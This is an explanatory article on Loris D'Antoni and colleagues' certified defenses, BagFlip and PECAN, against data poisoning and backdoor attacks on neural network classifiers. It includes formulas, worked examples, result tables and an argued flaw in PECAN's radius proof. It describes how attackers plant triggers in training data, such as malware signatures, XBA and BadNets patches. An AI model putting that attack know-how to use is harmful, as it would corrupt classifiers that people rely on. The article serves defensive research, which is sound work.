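# Loris D'Antoni's certified defenses for neural networks against data poisoning and backdoor attacks

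## Data poisoning, backdoors and what a certificate promises

Loris D'Antoni is a computer scientist who works on program verification, the field that develops mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended. He received his doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 2015, spent nine years on the faculty of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and moved in 2024 to the University of California San Diego, where he is now Jacobs Faculty Scholar and Professor, according to UC San Diego's page *Loris D'Antoni*. Most of his research is on generating or checking ordinary programs automatically. He has also co-written a series of machine learning papers on how to prove that tampering with a classifier's training data cannot change its predictions.

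Two of those papers present defenses for neural networks. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) builds a proof from random sampling and noise. *PECAN* (2023, last revised in May 2024), by the same three authors, builds one by splitting the training data among many networks. Yuhao Zhang was a doctoral student at Wisconsin at the time, advised by D'Antoni and Aws Albarghouthi, who works on the automated synthesis and verification of programs.

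D'Antoni's public remarks on why such work matters are about software in general. In *“Great Department, Great People!”* (2025), a UC San Diego profile of him, he spoke of helping people write code with fewer bugs, "preventing internet outages or websites not responding". In *Research Statement*, Zhang argues more specifically that software such as driving systems and malware detectors must behave as intended, and that deep learning makes this so hard to prove that developers often have only experimental evidence, or no guarantee at all.

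### How poisoning works

A neural network classifier learns from labeled examples how to sort inputs into categories, so anyone who controls some of the examples has some influence over how it sorts. Data poisoning is the abuse of that influence. Developers who gather training data from many sources, for instance by scraping the web, give outsiders a chance to poison it.

Both papers illustrate the danger with malware detection. An attacker inserts a signature, such as a particular line of code, into some harmless programs and gets them into the training set. The attacker doesn't need to change their labels, since the programs really are harmless. The network learns to associate the signature, called the trigger, with harmless software. This learned association is the backdoor. When the attacker later puts the same line into malware, the network classifies it as harmless. Giorgio Severi and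 colleagues published a more refined version in 2021, the explanation-guided backdoor attack (XBA). The attacker first finds the program features that most influence the model's output, then sets them to chosen values in a small share of the harmless training programs and later gives the malware the same values.

This is a backdoor attack because the attacker changes both the training data and the input to the trained model. A trigger-less attack changes only the training data, and an evasion attack changes only the input.

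A backdoor attack poisons the training data and adds a trigger to the test input, so a defense against only one of these does not stop it. A certificate against trigger-less attacks covers only the unmodified test input and no longer applies once the attacker adds a trigger. Evasion certification proves that small changes to an input do not change a trained network's prediction, but if the training data were poisoned, that prediction may differ from the one a clean network would give. In the PECAN paper, Zhang and colleagues broke certified defenses of both kinds with backdoor attacks.

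### The guarantee

The formal statement treats training and prediction as a single algorithm, A. Write A(D, x) for the answer that A gives on input x after training on dataset D. The algorithm has to be deterministic, which developers can arrange by fixing the random seeds. Let S(D, r) be the collection of all datasets that the attacker could make from D by tampering with at most r examples, and let π(x) be the collection of all versions of x that the attacker could make by adding a trigger. Both collections include the untouched original. The prediction on x is robust to backdoor attacks when

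A(D′, x′) = A(D, x) for every D′ in S(D, r) and every x′ in π(x).

This means that the model gives the same answer as it would with clean training data and a clean input, whichever allowed poisoned dataset it learns from and whichever allowed trigger the attacker adds. A certificate is a proof of this statement for one test input. The statement reduces to robustness against trigger-less attacks if π(x) contains only x itself, and to robustness against evasion if r is zero.

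A certificate's guarantee depends on the two collections, which together make up the perturbation space. The attacker in BagFlip alters existing examples and may change one feature per example under F1, up to three under F3, and any number under F∞. In a black-and-white image a feature is a pixel, so under F1 the attacker may flip one pixel in each poisoned training image and one in the test image. The attacker in PECAN may also insert and delete training examples, and a modification counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. A five-pixel trigger lies outside F1, so an F1 certificate does not protect against it.

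The formula starts from clean data, but a developer usually has only a dataset that may already be poisoned. The guarantee still applies, because if the poisoned set is within r changes of the clean one, the clean one is also within r changes of the poisoned one. A certificate computed on the suspect data therefore proves that clean data would have led to the same answer, provided the attacker stayed within the limits. Zhang and colleagues prove this as a separate theorem for PECAN.

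The formula does not include the true label, so a certificate guarantees that the prediction will stay the same, even though it may be wrong. If a network trained on clean data would classify a piece of malware as harmless, a certificate for that input proves only that the attacker cannot change that classification. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) acknowledge in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* that their own tool may certify that a model will always give the wrong label.

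Nobody can establish the guarantee by trying every possible dataset, because each would need its own training run. Zhang and colleagues put the number of possible datasets above 10³⁰ for a training set of 1,000 examples of which the attacker may alter ten. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten examples out of 1,000, and if the attacker can alter each chosen example in five ways, that figure grows by a factor of 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million.

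It is also much harder to trace mathematically how tampering affects training than to analyze a finished network. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) explain why in *FullCert*. A prediction takes one input and one pass through the network, whereas training takes repeated forward and backward passes over many examples, any number of which the attacker may have altered. Exactly certifying even the single pass is NP-complete, which makes it computationally very hard.

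### Radius and accuracy

The certified radius of a test input is the largest r for which the defense can prove the guarantee. It is a lower bound, since a prediction may survive more tampering than anyone can prove. Because radii differ between inputs, two percentages summarize the results over a whole test set. Normal accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right, certified or not. Certified accuracy is the share that it gets right and that also have a large enough radius for a given poisoning amount R, the percentage of the training set that the attacker is assumed to have modified.

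Suppose a classifier trained on 1,000 examples gets eight of ten test inputs right, so its normal accuracy is 80%. Seven of the eight right answers have certified radii of 15, 12, 10, 8, 5, 3 and 0, and the eighth has no certificate. The two wrong answers have certified radii of 20 and 2.

- At R = 0 the certified accuracy is 70%. The answer with radius 0 is provably safe from a trigger as long as nobody has touched the training data, and the uncertified one lacks even that assurance.
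- At R = 0.5%, or five modified examples, five right answers qualify and certified accuracy is 50%.
- At R = 1% it is 30%.
- At R = 2% it is zero, because the only input with a radius of 20 is one that the classifier got wrong.

If these were PECAN radii, each modification would use two units of the radius, so an input would need a radius of 10 at R = 0.5%, and certified accuracy at that R would be 30% instead of 50%.

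Certified accuracy is thus a worst-case figure. The classifier gets at least that share of the test set right, whatever the attacker does inside the perturbation space.

The experiments measured these quantities on standard image and software datasets. The BagFlip experiments used all the datasets below, and the PECAN experiments used MNIST, CIFAR10, CIFAR10-02 and EMBER.

| Dataset | Contents | Training examples | Test examples | Features |
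|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 10,000 | 784 |
| MNIST-17 | Only the digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 2,163 | 784 |
| MNIST-01 | Only the digits 0 and 1 | 12,665 | 2,115 | 784 |
| CIFAR10 | Small color photographs in ten classes | 50,000 | 10,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR10-02 | Two of those ten classes | 10,000 | 2,000 | 3,072 |
| EMBER | Malware and harmless software | 600,000 | 200,000 | 2,351 |
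| Contagio | Malware and harmless software | 6,000 | 4,000 | 135 |

A poisoning amount of 1% means 600 images on MNIST and 6,000 programs on EMBER.

### Why proofs, and what was missing in 2022

Most defenses against poisoning are empirical, meaning that their designers test them against known attacks and report the results. Zhang and colleagues object that such defenses work only against particular attacks and that new attacks get around them. Lorenz and colleagues similarly object that attackers can get around these defenses by adapting to them.

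A later review supports these criticisms. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that researchers almost never test a defense against an attacker who knows about it. More than 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR10, and only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much harder image collection. When the reviewers re-ran selected defenses on harder data and against stealthier, adaptive attacks, the defenses performed substantially worse. The criticism about easy datasets also applies to BagFlip and PECAN, but the one about untested attackers applies less because a proof covers every attack in the perturbation space, including those nobody has invented yet.

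D'Antoni and Albarghouthi had begun with a simpler model, the decision tree, which classifies an input through a short series of yes-or-no tests. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, presented Antidote, a tool that analyzes all the possible training sets at once by tracking ranges instead of exact numbers. In their small example, an input lands in a branch with seven white training points and two black ones, so the tree calls it white with probability 7/9. If an attacker planted up to two of the points, the true proportion of white points lies between 5/7 and 1. Because that range is entirely above one half, Antidote proves the answer "white" without training the 92 trees that a case-by-case check would need. On images of the digits 1 and 7, it proved 38 of 100 test predictions safe against 64 planted examples, about half a percent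 of the training set. For one image of a 7, it proved the prediction safe against 192 planted examples, which covers about 10⁴³² datasets, in 90 seconds. Meyer and colleagues extended the method to missing records and wrong labels, including errors confined to one demographic group. Their results varied widely between datasets. With up to 0.2% of labels wrong, they could certify 94.5% of test predictions on a drug-use dataset and 47.8% on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending.

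These proofs hold only for decision trees and do not cover triggers. By 2022, other researchers had certificates that applied to neural networks, but these were limited too. Training many models on random samples of the data, or on separate parts of it, gave useful certificates for any type of model, but only against trigger-less attacks. One method also handled backdoors, but only for nearest-neighbor classifiers, which label an input by looking up the most similar training examples. The methods that covered backdoors for any model gave very weak guarantees. One of them, by Binghui Wang and colleagues, used a training set of 100 black-and-white digits and could guarantee an unchanged answer against what Lorenz and colleagues describe as the modification of two pixels. Nobody had a certificate against backdoors that was large enough to be useful and worked for any model.

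BagFlip and PECAN both certify against data poisoning and backdoor attacks without analyzing the training process. Zhang's *Integrity of Deep Learning Model Training* describes this approach as treating training and prediction together as a closed box. The defenses train many models on different subsets of the data and derive their proofs from how those models vote.

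## BagFlip: a proof from random sampling and noise

BagFlip trains 1,000 networks, each on a small random sample of the training data with random noise added, and predicts the label that most of them predict. Sampling and noise were separate defenses before Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni combined them.

### Why sampling alone stops early

Both defenses are forms of randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) applied the technique to evasion attacks. The defender classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. Two nearly identical inputs produce largely the same noisy copies, so the votes on them cannot differ by much, however the classifier works. The defender controls the noise and can use it to calculate the largest possible difference without analyzing the classifier.

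The same argument covers training data if the defender randomizes the training set instead of the input. One way to do this is bagging (short for bootstrap aggregating). The defender draws k training examples at random, with replacement, trains a classifier on this "bag", repeats this many times and takes a majority vote of the classifiers. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that this gives certificates against trigger-less attacks. If k is small and poisoned examples are rare, most bags contain no poison, so most votes stay the same. With bags of 100 images and 1,000 networks, they certified 91.1% of MNIST test images against an attacker who could alter, insert or delete 100 training images.

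The proof works only when the amount of poison is small, though. Each draw avoids the poison with probability 1 − R, so a whole bag is clean with probability (1 − R)ᵏ. The defender must assume that a bag with even one poisoned example produces a network that votes as the attacker wants, so the proof fails once half the bags contain poison. For k = 100 that happens at R = 0.69%, because 0.9931¹⁰⁰ is about one half. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues found that the certified accuracy of Bagging, as they call this defense, fell to zero after R = 0.66%. Bags of 50 would double the limit to about 1.4%, but networks trained on fewer examples are less accurate.

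### What the noise adds

BagFlip keeps the bags and adds noise to their contents. The defender does the following:

1. Draw k training examples at random, with replacement.
2. Keep each feature of each drawn example with probability ρ, and otherwise change it to one of its other possible values at random. If the attacker may change labels, treat the labels in the same way.
3. To cover backdoor attacks, add the same noise to the test input.
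4. Train a network on the noisy bag and record its answer.
5. Repeat this N = 1,000 times and take the most common answer.

The number in a name like BagFlip-0.8 is ρ. At that setting, the noise flips about 157 of the 784 pixels in a black-and-white digit. If a feature has K other possible values, the noise flips it to any particular one of them with probability γ = (1 − ρ)/K. The method needs features with a limited number of values, which *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) lists among the limits of earlier backdoor certificates. Zhang and colleagues therefore reduced CIFAR10's features to four values each and those of the other datasets to two.

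Noise helps because a poisoned example and its clean original can produce the same noisy copy. Suppose the attacker turns one white pixel black, and ρ = 0.8. That pixel is white in 80% of the noisy copies of the original and in 20% of the noisy copies of the poisoned image, so the two sets of copies overlap by 40%. Bagging's proof treats the vote from every bag that contains the poisoned image as lost. BagFlip's proof can keep some of those votes, because clean data could have produced many of the same bags.

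### The worst case

The next step is to calculate how many votes the winning answer, y*, is guaranteed to get. In a problem with two classes, let p* be the probability that a network trained on a random noisy bag predicts y*. The defender wants to show that this probability would stay above one half if up to r training examples were different. The defender cannot measure the probability after such changes directly, because they do not know which examples the attacker chose or how those examples changed.

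The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, gives the lowest value the probability could take. Call each combination of a noisy bag and a noisy test input an outcome. Every outcome has one probability under the data at hand and another under the altered data. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, describe the least robust model as one that answers y* on outcomes that are likely under the data at hand and unlikely under the altered data. To construct it, the defender sorts the outcomes by the ratio of the first probability to the second, highest first, and assigns y* from the top until the assigned outcomes have a total probability of p* under the data at hand. Their total probability under the altered data is the lower bound. If it is above one half, y* wins the vote whatever the learning algorithm does.

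Zhang and colleagues give an example with four outcomes. Its numbers fit a training set of two one-pixel images, with bags of one image each, ρ = 0.8, and an attacker who flips the pixel of the second image.

| Outcome | Probability, data at hand | Probability, altered data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second image, copy has the original color | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| First image, pixel kept | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
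| First image, pixel flipped | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Second image, copy has the attacker's color | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Suppose p* = 0.95. The worst-case algorithm predicts y* on the first three rows, which have a total probability of 0.9 under the data at hand and 0.6 under the altered data. The remaining 0.05 must come from the last row, whose outcome is four times as likely under the altered data, so it adds 0.2. The bound is 0.8, and the certificate holds. Without noise, the certificate would fail, because bags with the second image would contribute nothing to the bound and bags with the first would contribute only the remaining 0.45.

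Real cases have far too many outcomes to list. A bag of 100 black-and-white digits has 78,400 pixels, and the noise can flip any combination of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore group the outcomes by two numbers. The first, c, is how many poisoned examples the bag contains. The second, t, is the number of flips that separate the noisy data from the data at hand, minus the number that separate them from the altered data. Clean examples add equally to both counts and cancel out. Each additional flip multiplies the probability of an outcome by γ/ρ, so every outcome in a group has the same ratio:

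(γ/ρ)ᵗ

In the table, t is −1 in the first row and 1 in the last, which gives ratios of 4 and 0.25.

The defender also needs the probability of each group. The number of poisoned draws follows the binomial distribution, so the probability of c poisoned draws is C(k, c) Rᶜ(1 − R)ᵏ⁻ᶜ, where C(k, c) is the number of ways to choose c of the k draws. To find the probability of each t, Zhang and colleagues use a formula from *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) to count the flip patterns that lead to it, adding one poisoned example at a time. Under F1 with black-and-white pixels, each poisoned example in the bag moves t up or down by one, and so does a trigger in the test input. The attacker does the most damage by using the whole allowance, so the defender only needs to check that case for each r. A binary search finds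 the largest r that passes.

A cruder bound in the paper's appendix shows more directly what the radius depends on. Against a trigger-less attack that changes s features per poisoned example, the certificate holds if

R < ln(1 / (4p*(1 − p*))) / (2ks(ρ − γ) ln(ρ/γ)).

For p* = 0.98, k = 100, s = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the right-hand side is about 1.5%, more than twice Bagging's upper limit. Doubling either the bag size or the number of changed features halves that percentage.

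### Computing time and confidence

The defender prepares the certificates in advance, as a table of the radius for every possible split of the 1,000 votes between the two leading labels. For MNIST the exact calculation took 85 hours on one processor core. Zhang and colleagues cut this to two hours by ignoring bags with many poisoned examples, which are rare when R is small. To keep the proof valid, they assume the worst case, in which all these bags voted for y* on the data at hand and would vote against it on the altered data.

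In the four-outcome example, ignoring the last row lowers p* from 0.95 to 0.85. The first row then contributes 0.1 and the middle two contribute 0.45, so the bound falls from 0.8 to 0.55, which is still enough. The loss is large here because the ignored row has a probability of 0.4 under the altered data. The loss is tiny in realistic cases. For example, with bags of 150 and R = 0.5%, ignoring all bags with more than six poisoned examples lowers the bound by at most 0.0000123.

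Bagging's table takes 16 seconds to prepare, so BagFlip is still much slower at this step. For both methods, training takes longer than preparing the table, at about 16 hours on one graphics processor for 1,000 MNIST networks.

The proof also requires a value for p*, which the defender can only estimate from the 1,000 votes. BagFlip uses a cautious lower limit instead of the observed share, and its certificates hold with 99.9% confidence. In most of the experiments, the defender divides the remaining 0.1% among all the test inputs, so the chance that even one certificate in the whole test set is wrong is at most 0.1%. With MNIST's 10,000 test images and ten classes, even a unanimous vote gives a lower limit of only 0.982 for p*. This lowers Bagging's ceiling from 0.69% to about 0.66%.

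For the same reason, the defender must decide in advance how many predictions the networks will make. Each prediction uses up part of the permitted 0.1%, and once that is gone the defender must train a new set of networks. Zhang and colleagues gave this as a reason to look for a deterministic method.

### Results against trigger-less attacks

The table gives certified accuracy, in percent, when the attacker changes only the training data. At R = 0, certified accuracy equals normal accuracy. "Less noise" means ρ = 0.9 on MNIST and 0.95 on EMBER, and "more noise" means ρ = 0.8 on MNIST and 0.9 on EMBER. Each bag held 100 images for MNIST or 300 programs for EMBER.

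| Dataset and attack | R (%) | Bagging | BagFlip, less noise | BagFlip, more noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, F1 | 0 | 94.54 | 93.62 | 90.72 |
| | 0.5 | 66.84 | 75.95 | 73.94 |
| | 1.0 | 0 | 27.73 | 46.20 |
| | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 24.23 |
| | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 5.07 |
| MNIST, F∞ | 0.27 | 85.45 | 83.62 | 74.50 |
| | 0.53 | 61.46 | 56.65 | 39.21 |
| EMBER, F1 | 0 | 82.65 | 79.17 | 78.18 |
| | 0.13 | 66.01 | 69.30 | 62.11 |
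| | 0.20 | 0 | 57.36 | 41.21 |
| | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 13.89 |
| EMBER, F∞ | 0.15 | 61.78 | 62.04 | 41.24 |
| | 0.20 | 0 | 30.36 | 11.64 |

BagFlip does best when the attacker changes many examples slightly. With one pixel changed in each of 600 MNIST images (R = 1%), Bagging certifies nothing, while BagFlip-0.8 certifies 46.20% of the test set. However, normal accuracy drops from 94.54% to 90.72%. Against very small attacks, the noise hurts more than it helps, and BagFlip-0.9 overtakes Bagging only after R = 0.19%.

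If the attacker may rewrite whole images (F∞), Bagging outperforms BagFlip on MNIST at every poisoning amount. Noise cannot hide many changes at once. At ρ = 0.8, the noisy copies of an image and of a version with eight changed pixels overlap by only 7%, compared with 40% for one changed pixel. Zhang and colleagues found that BagFlip-0.8's results for eight changed pixels were almost the same as for F∞, and that Bagging did better for eight or more. EMBER is a partial exception, since BagFlip-0.95 still certifies 30.36% at R = 0.20% under F∞. At that poisoning amount, Bagging certifies nothing with bags of 300 but 14.74% with bags of 280, so its result depends heavily on bag size. Zhang and colleagues did not search for BagFlip's best combination of bag size and noise because of the computation required.

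Bagging also does better than BagFlip when the attacker can change only labels. Each example has just one label, so the attacker can already change everything within reach, and random label flips only make the networks less accurate. BagFlip did outperform LabelFlip, the defense from *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020). On MNIST, LabelFlip's normal accuracy was below 60%, compared with 89.2% for BagFlip-0.95.

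### Results against backdoor attacks

Bagging has no certificate against triggers, so Zhang and colleagues compared BagFlip with two noise-based defenses that have one. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, presented the method that the BagFlip paper calls FeatFlip. It randomly flips features and labels throughout the training set, and features in the test input. It does not sample from the training set, so every network trains on all the poison. In their 100-digit experiment, Wang and colleagues used 10,000 networks and certified 36% of test images against two changes in total across the training set and the test input. They concluded that the approach was feasible in theory but had limited effectiveness. The method also scales badly, because its lookup table for the full MNIST dataset would need about 8,000 terabytes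 of memory.

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, instead add Gaussian noise, which shifts each feature by a random amount, to the training examples. If r examples contain the same trigger δ, the certificate holds when

‖δ‖₂ < (σ / 2√r) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the size of the trigger (the square root of the sum of its squared feature changes), σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are bounds on the vote shares of the two leading labels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The limit on trigger size shrinks in proportion to 1/√r. With σ = 0.5 and a unanimous vote of 1,000 networks, it is about 1.23/√r. A pixel that goes from black to white has size 1, so the certificate covers that trigger in one training image but not in two. RAB's guarantee is also narrower than BagFlip's. RAB guarantees that an input with a trigger gets the same answer as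 it would after training without triggers, but that answer may differ from the one for the clean input.

The next table compares normal and certified accuracy in percent. The attacker can change one feature or label per training example on MNIST-17, and one feature on the other two datasets. The rival defense is FeatFlip on MNIST-17 and RAB on the other two. "Less noise" now means ρ = 0.95 on MNIST-17 and 0.8 on the others, and "more noise" means 0.9 and 0.7.

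| Dataset | Measure | Rival defense | BagFlip, less noise | BagFlip, more noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-17 | Normal accuracy | 98 | 97 | 97 |
| | Certified at R = 0 | 36 | 81 | 72 |
| | Certified at R = 0.5% | 0 | 60 | 46 |
| | Certified at R = 1% | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| MNIST-01 | Normal accuracy | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| | Certified at R = 0 | 74.4 | 98.4 | 98.0 |
| | Certified at R = 1.5% | 0 | 96.5 | 95.8 |
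| | Certified at R = 3% | 0 | 84.6 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR10-02 | Normal accuracy | 73.3 | 73.1 | 71.7 |
| | Certified at R = 0 | 0 | 16.8 | 41.0 |
| | Certified at R = 0.1% | 0 | 11.0 | 34.6 |
| | Certified at R = 0.2% | 0 | 6.8 | 29.2 |

BagFlip's lead is large, but the comparisons are not entirely even. Zhang and colleagues took the competitors' figures from the original papers, and FeatFlip's come from its 100-digit experiment. For the comparison with RAB, they trained BagFlip on data in which BadNets, an established backdoor attack, had modified 10% of the examples. That is far more poisoning than the amounts in the table, so these figures do not show that BagFlip undid the attack. To match RAB, they also set the 99.9% confidence for each prediction separately, which makes certificates easier to obtain.

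BagFlip fails against backdoors on harder datasets. Its certified accuracy on the full CIFAR10 dataset is zero even at R = 0, when the attacker changes only one feature of the test input, and its certified radius on EMBER is almost zero. It certifies some predictions on MNIST and Contagio, though far fewer than against trigger-less attacks.

The worst-case calculation suggests why. In a two-class problem with clean training data, a trigger that changes one feature, and two possible values per feature, y* needs more than 87.5% of the votes for a certificate at ρ = 0.8 and more than 97.4% at ρ = 0.95, the setting for EMBER. With CIFAR10's four values per feature, the threshold is about 96% at ρ = 0.8 and 93% at ρ = 0.7, which fits the better result of BagFlip-0.7 on CIFAR10-02. More noise lowers the threshold but makes it harder for the networks to classify correctly. BagFlip applies the same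 amount of noise to everything, so Zhang and colleagues suggest adjusting it for labels and important features.

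## PECAN: a proof from splitting the data among many networks

BagFlip's noise makes its networks less accurate, and its certificates cover only a fixed number of predictions before the defender must retrain. In PECAN, short for "Partitioning data and Ensembling of Certified neurAl Networks", Zhang and colleagues instead split the training data so that each poisoned example reaches only one network. They then use an existing evasion certification method to find the networks whose votes a trigger cannot change. PECAN uses no noise or random sampling, so its certificates hold with certainty and the defender can use the same networks for any number of predictions.

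### Splitting the data

The first step is deep partition aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi introduced in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) as a defense against trigger-less attacks. A hash function, a fixed rule for turning data into a number, assigns each training example to one of n partitions. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by n and use the remainder as the partition number. With 1,000 partitions, an image whose pixel values add up to 31,415 goes into partition 415.

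The rule that assigns examples to partitions must depend only on the example itself. If it depended on the example's position in the dataset, inserting one example could move all the later ones to different partitions and change every network. The defender trains one network on each partition and takes a majority vote. Sorting the examples and fixing the random seeds ensures that the same partition always produces the same network.

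Inserting or deleting an example changes only one partition, and so at most one vote. A modified example may have a different hash value and move to another partition, which can change two votes, so a modification counts as two changes.

Each changed vote can shrink the winner's lead by two, since the winner loses a vote and a rival gains one. The prediction is therefore safe if the number of changes is at most half the lead. This calculation is pessimistic because, as *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) points out, it assumes that a single changed label can be enough to flip a network's vote. Even so, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR10.

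DPA's certificate does not cover triggers, which may fool even a clean network in the same way as an evasion attack. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) argues that defenses like DPA also stop backdoor attacks, but it assumes that a trigger fails when the attacker has not poisoned any training data. PECAN's second step checks whether a trigger could fool each network.

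### Certifying each vote

The defender runs an evasion certification method on each network to check whether any allowed trigger could change that network's answer on the test input. If the method proves that none can, the network's vote is certified; otherwise, the network abstains. A network may abstain even when no harmful trigger exists, because the method can be too imprecise to prove that.

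In most experiments, the method is CROWN-IBP, which a different group, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), presented in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. It bounds a network's outputs in two passes:

- The forward pass starts with the range of values that each input feature could take and works out the range of every neuron, layer by layer. If two features each lie between 0 and 1, a neuron that computes twice the first minus the second lies between −1 and 2. This is fast, but the ranges become too wide because the calculation ignores how neurons depend on one another.
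- The backward pass replaces each neuron's bent response curve with straight lines that enclose it. Working back from the output, it expresses the predicted label's lead over each other label as a simple linear function of the input, whose minimum is easy to find.

If the minimum lead over every other label is above zero, no allowed change to the input can alter the answer.

Zhang and colleagues also train the networks with CROWN-IBP, because ordinary training produces networks that are harder to certify. Training starts with the usual objective and gradually shifts to the worst-case bounds. CROWN-IBP abstains more often on deeper and more complex networks, so their main experiments use simple networks with four fully connected layers.

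PECAN can use any deterministic evasion certification method, so it can benefit as those methods improve. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) found that CROWN-IBP still gives some of the strongest guarantees when developers want high accuracy on clean inputs, while two newer methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, do better when they want high certified accuracy. *FocusBranch* (2026) gives a method for proving robustness to changes in a few features, the kind of trigger PECAN's main experiments allow.

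### From votes to a radius

PECAN's prediction, y*, is the label with the most votes, including votes from networks that abstain in the certification step. The runner-up, y′, is the label with the second most. The certified radius depends on three counts:

- N1 is the number of certified votes for y*.
- N2 is the number of certified votes for y′.
- N3 is the number of abstentions.

Suppose the attacker makes r changes to the training data and adds a trigger to the input. The changes affect at most r partitions, and the proof assumes that the attacker completely controls the votes of the networks trained on them. It also assumes that the trigger gives the attacker all N3 uncertified votes. The remaining networks were trained on unchanged data and have certified votes, so their votes stay the same.

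In the worst case, y* keeps N1 − r votes and y′ ends up with N2 + r + N3. Ties go to the label with the lower number, so y* needs an extra vote if its number is higher than that of y′. Let the tie term be 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Then y* still wins if

N1 − r ≥ N2 + r + N3 + tie term,

and the largest whole number that satisfies this is

r = ⌊(N1 − N2 − N3 − tie term) / 2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

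For example, suppose that 15 of 20 networks cast certified votes for malware (label 1), two cast certified votes for harmless (label 0), and three abstain. The radius is (15 − 2 − 3 − 1)/2 = 4.5, rounded down to 4, which covers four insertions or two modifications. Even then, malware wins by at least 11 votes to 9. A fifth insertion could produce a 10–10 tie, which harmless would win.

If the number inside the brackets is negative, PECAN gives no certificate, even against a trigger alone. If no network abstains, the formula is the same as DPA's.

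The proof also works when the defender has only poisoned data and an input with a trigger, because the clean versions lie within the same limits. The defender calculates r from the data at hand.

### A gap in the proof

The attacker could also promote a label other than the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues rule this out by stating that no other label can end up with more votes than the runner-up could. This is not always true with three or more labels. They choose the runner-up by counting all votes, but N2 includes only the runner-up's certified votes. A third-place label may have more certified votes than the runner-up.

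A small calculation, which is not in the paper, shows the problem. Suppose 15 networks vote as follows:

| Label | Certified votes | Uncertified votes | Total | Total after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

Label 1 is the runner-up, so the formula gives (10 − 0 − 3)/2 = 3.5, which rounds down to a radius of 3. But an attacker who poisons three of label 0's partitions can move those votes to label 2, and a trigger can move the three uncertified votes there too. Label 2 then wins 8 to 7, even though the attacker stayed within the certified radius.

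The fix is to calculate the radius against every rival label and use the smallest result. In this example, label 2 gives (10 − 2 − 3)/2 = 2.5, so the correct radius is 2. Levine and Feizi's formula for DPA already accounts for every rival label.

The error does not affect two-class results, because there is only one rival class. With more classes, the published formula can overstate a radius by at most about half the number of abstentions, so some of the radii for MNIST and CIFAR10 may be too large. The paper's last revision, dated 20 May 2024, still contains the faulty step, and no correction appears to have followed.

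### Tests against BadNets

Zhang and colleagues also tested PECAN against two real backdoor attacks. In these tests, PECAN as a whole abstained if the certified radius was too small for the assumed amount of poisoning. An attack succeeded only if PECAN gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

BadNets adds a patch of pixels to some training images and gives them a label the attacker chooses. The researchers used it to poison 0.2% of the training data, or 120 images in MNIST and 20 in CIFAR10-02. They trained 600 networks for MNIST and 100 for CIFAR10-02.

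To certify the votes, they used a patch defense from Xiang and Mittal's *PatchGuard++* (2021). The defense uses networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small region of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a limited number of features. It slides a mask across these features and repeats the prediction at each position. At least one position hides every corrupted feature. If a masked prediction differs from the original and has confidence above a threshold τ, the defense raises an alert.

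Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold τ that gave the largest difference between accuracy and attack success rate. A defender who has not seen the attack could not choose it this way. On MNIST the best value for PECAN was 1. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so no alert is possible and no network abstains, which makes PECAN identical to DPA. The MNIST result therefore supports splitting the data but not certifying the votes. On CIFAR10-02 the chosen value was 0.99, which allows an alert only when the confidence of a masked prediction exceeds that. PatchGuard++ on its own still had a considerable attack success rate at every threshold.

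### Tests against a malware backdoor

The second attack was XBA, the explanation-guided attack on malware detectors. Zhang and colleagues used it to modify three features in 600 of EMBER's training programs (0.1%) and added the same trigger to malware in the test set. PECAN and DPA each used 3,000 networks. The table gives the results in percent. The "always answers" version of PECAN returns the majority vote without certifying it.

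| Defense | Triggered malware: attack success | Triggered malware: correct | Triggered malware: abstains | Clean test set: correct | Clean test set: abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.16 | 32.84 | – | 98.37 | – |
| DPA | 33.91 | 41.89 | 24.20 | 79.06 | 5.20 |
| CROWN-IBP, one network | 6.64 | 28.87 | 64.49 | 62.04 | 32.27 |
| PECAN | 2.19 | 29.46 | 68.35 | 42.44 | 56.42 |
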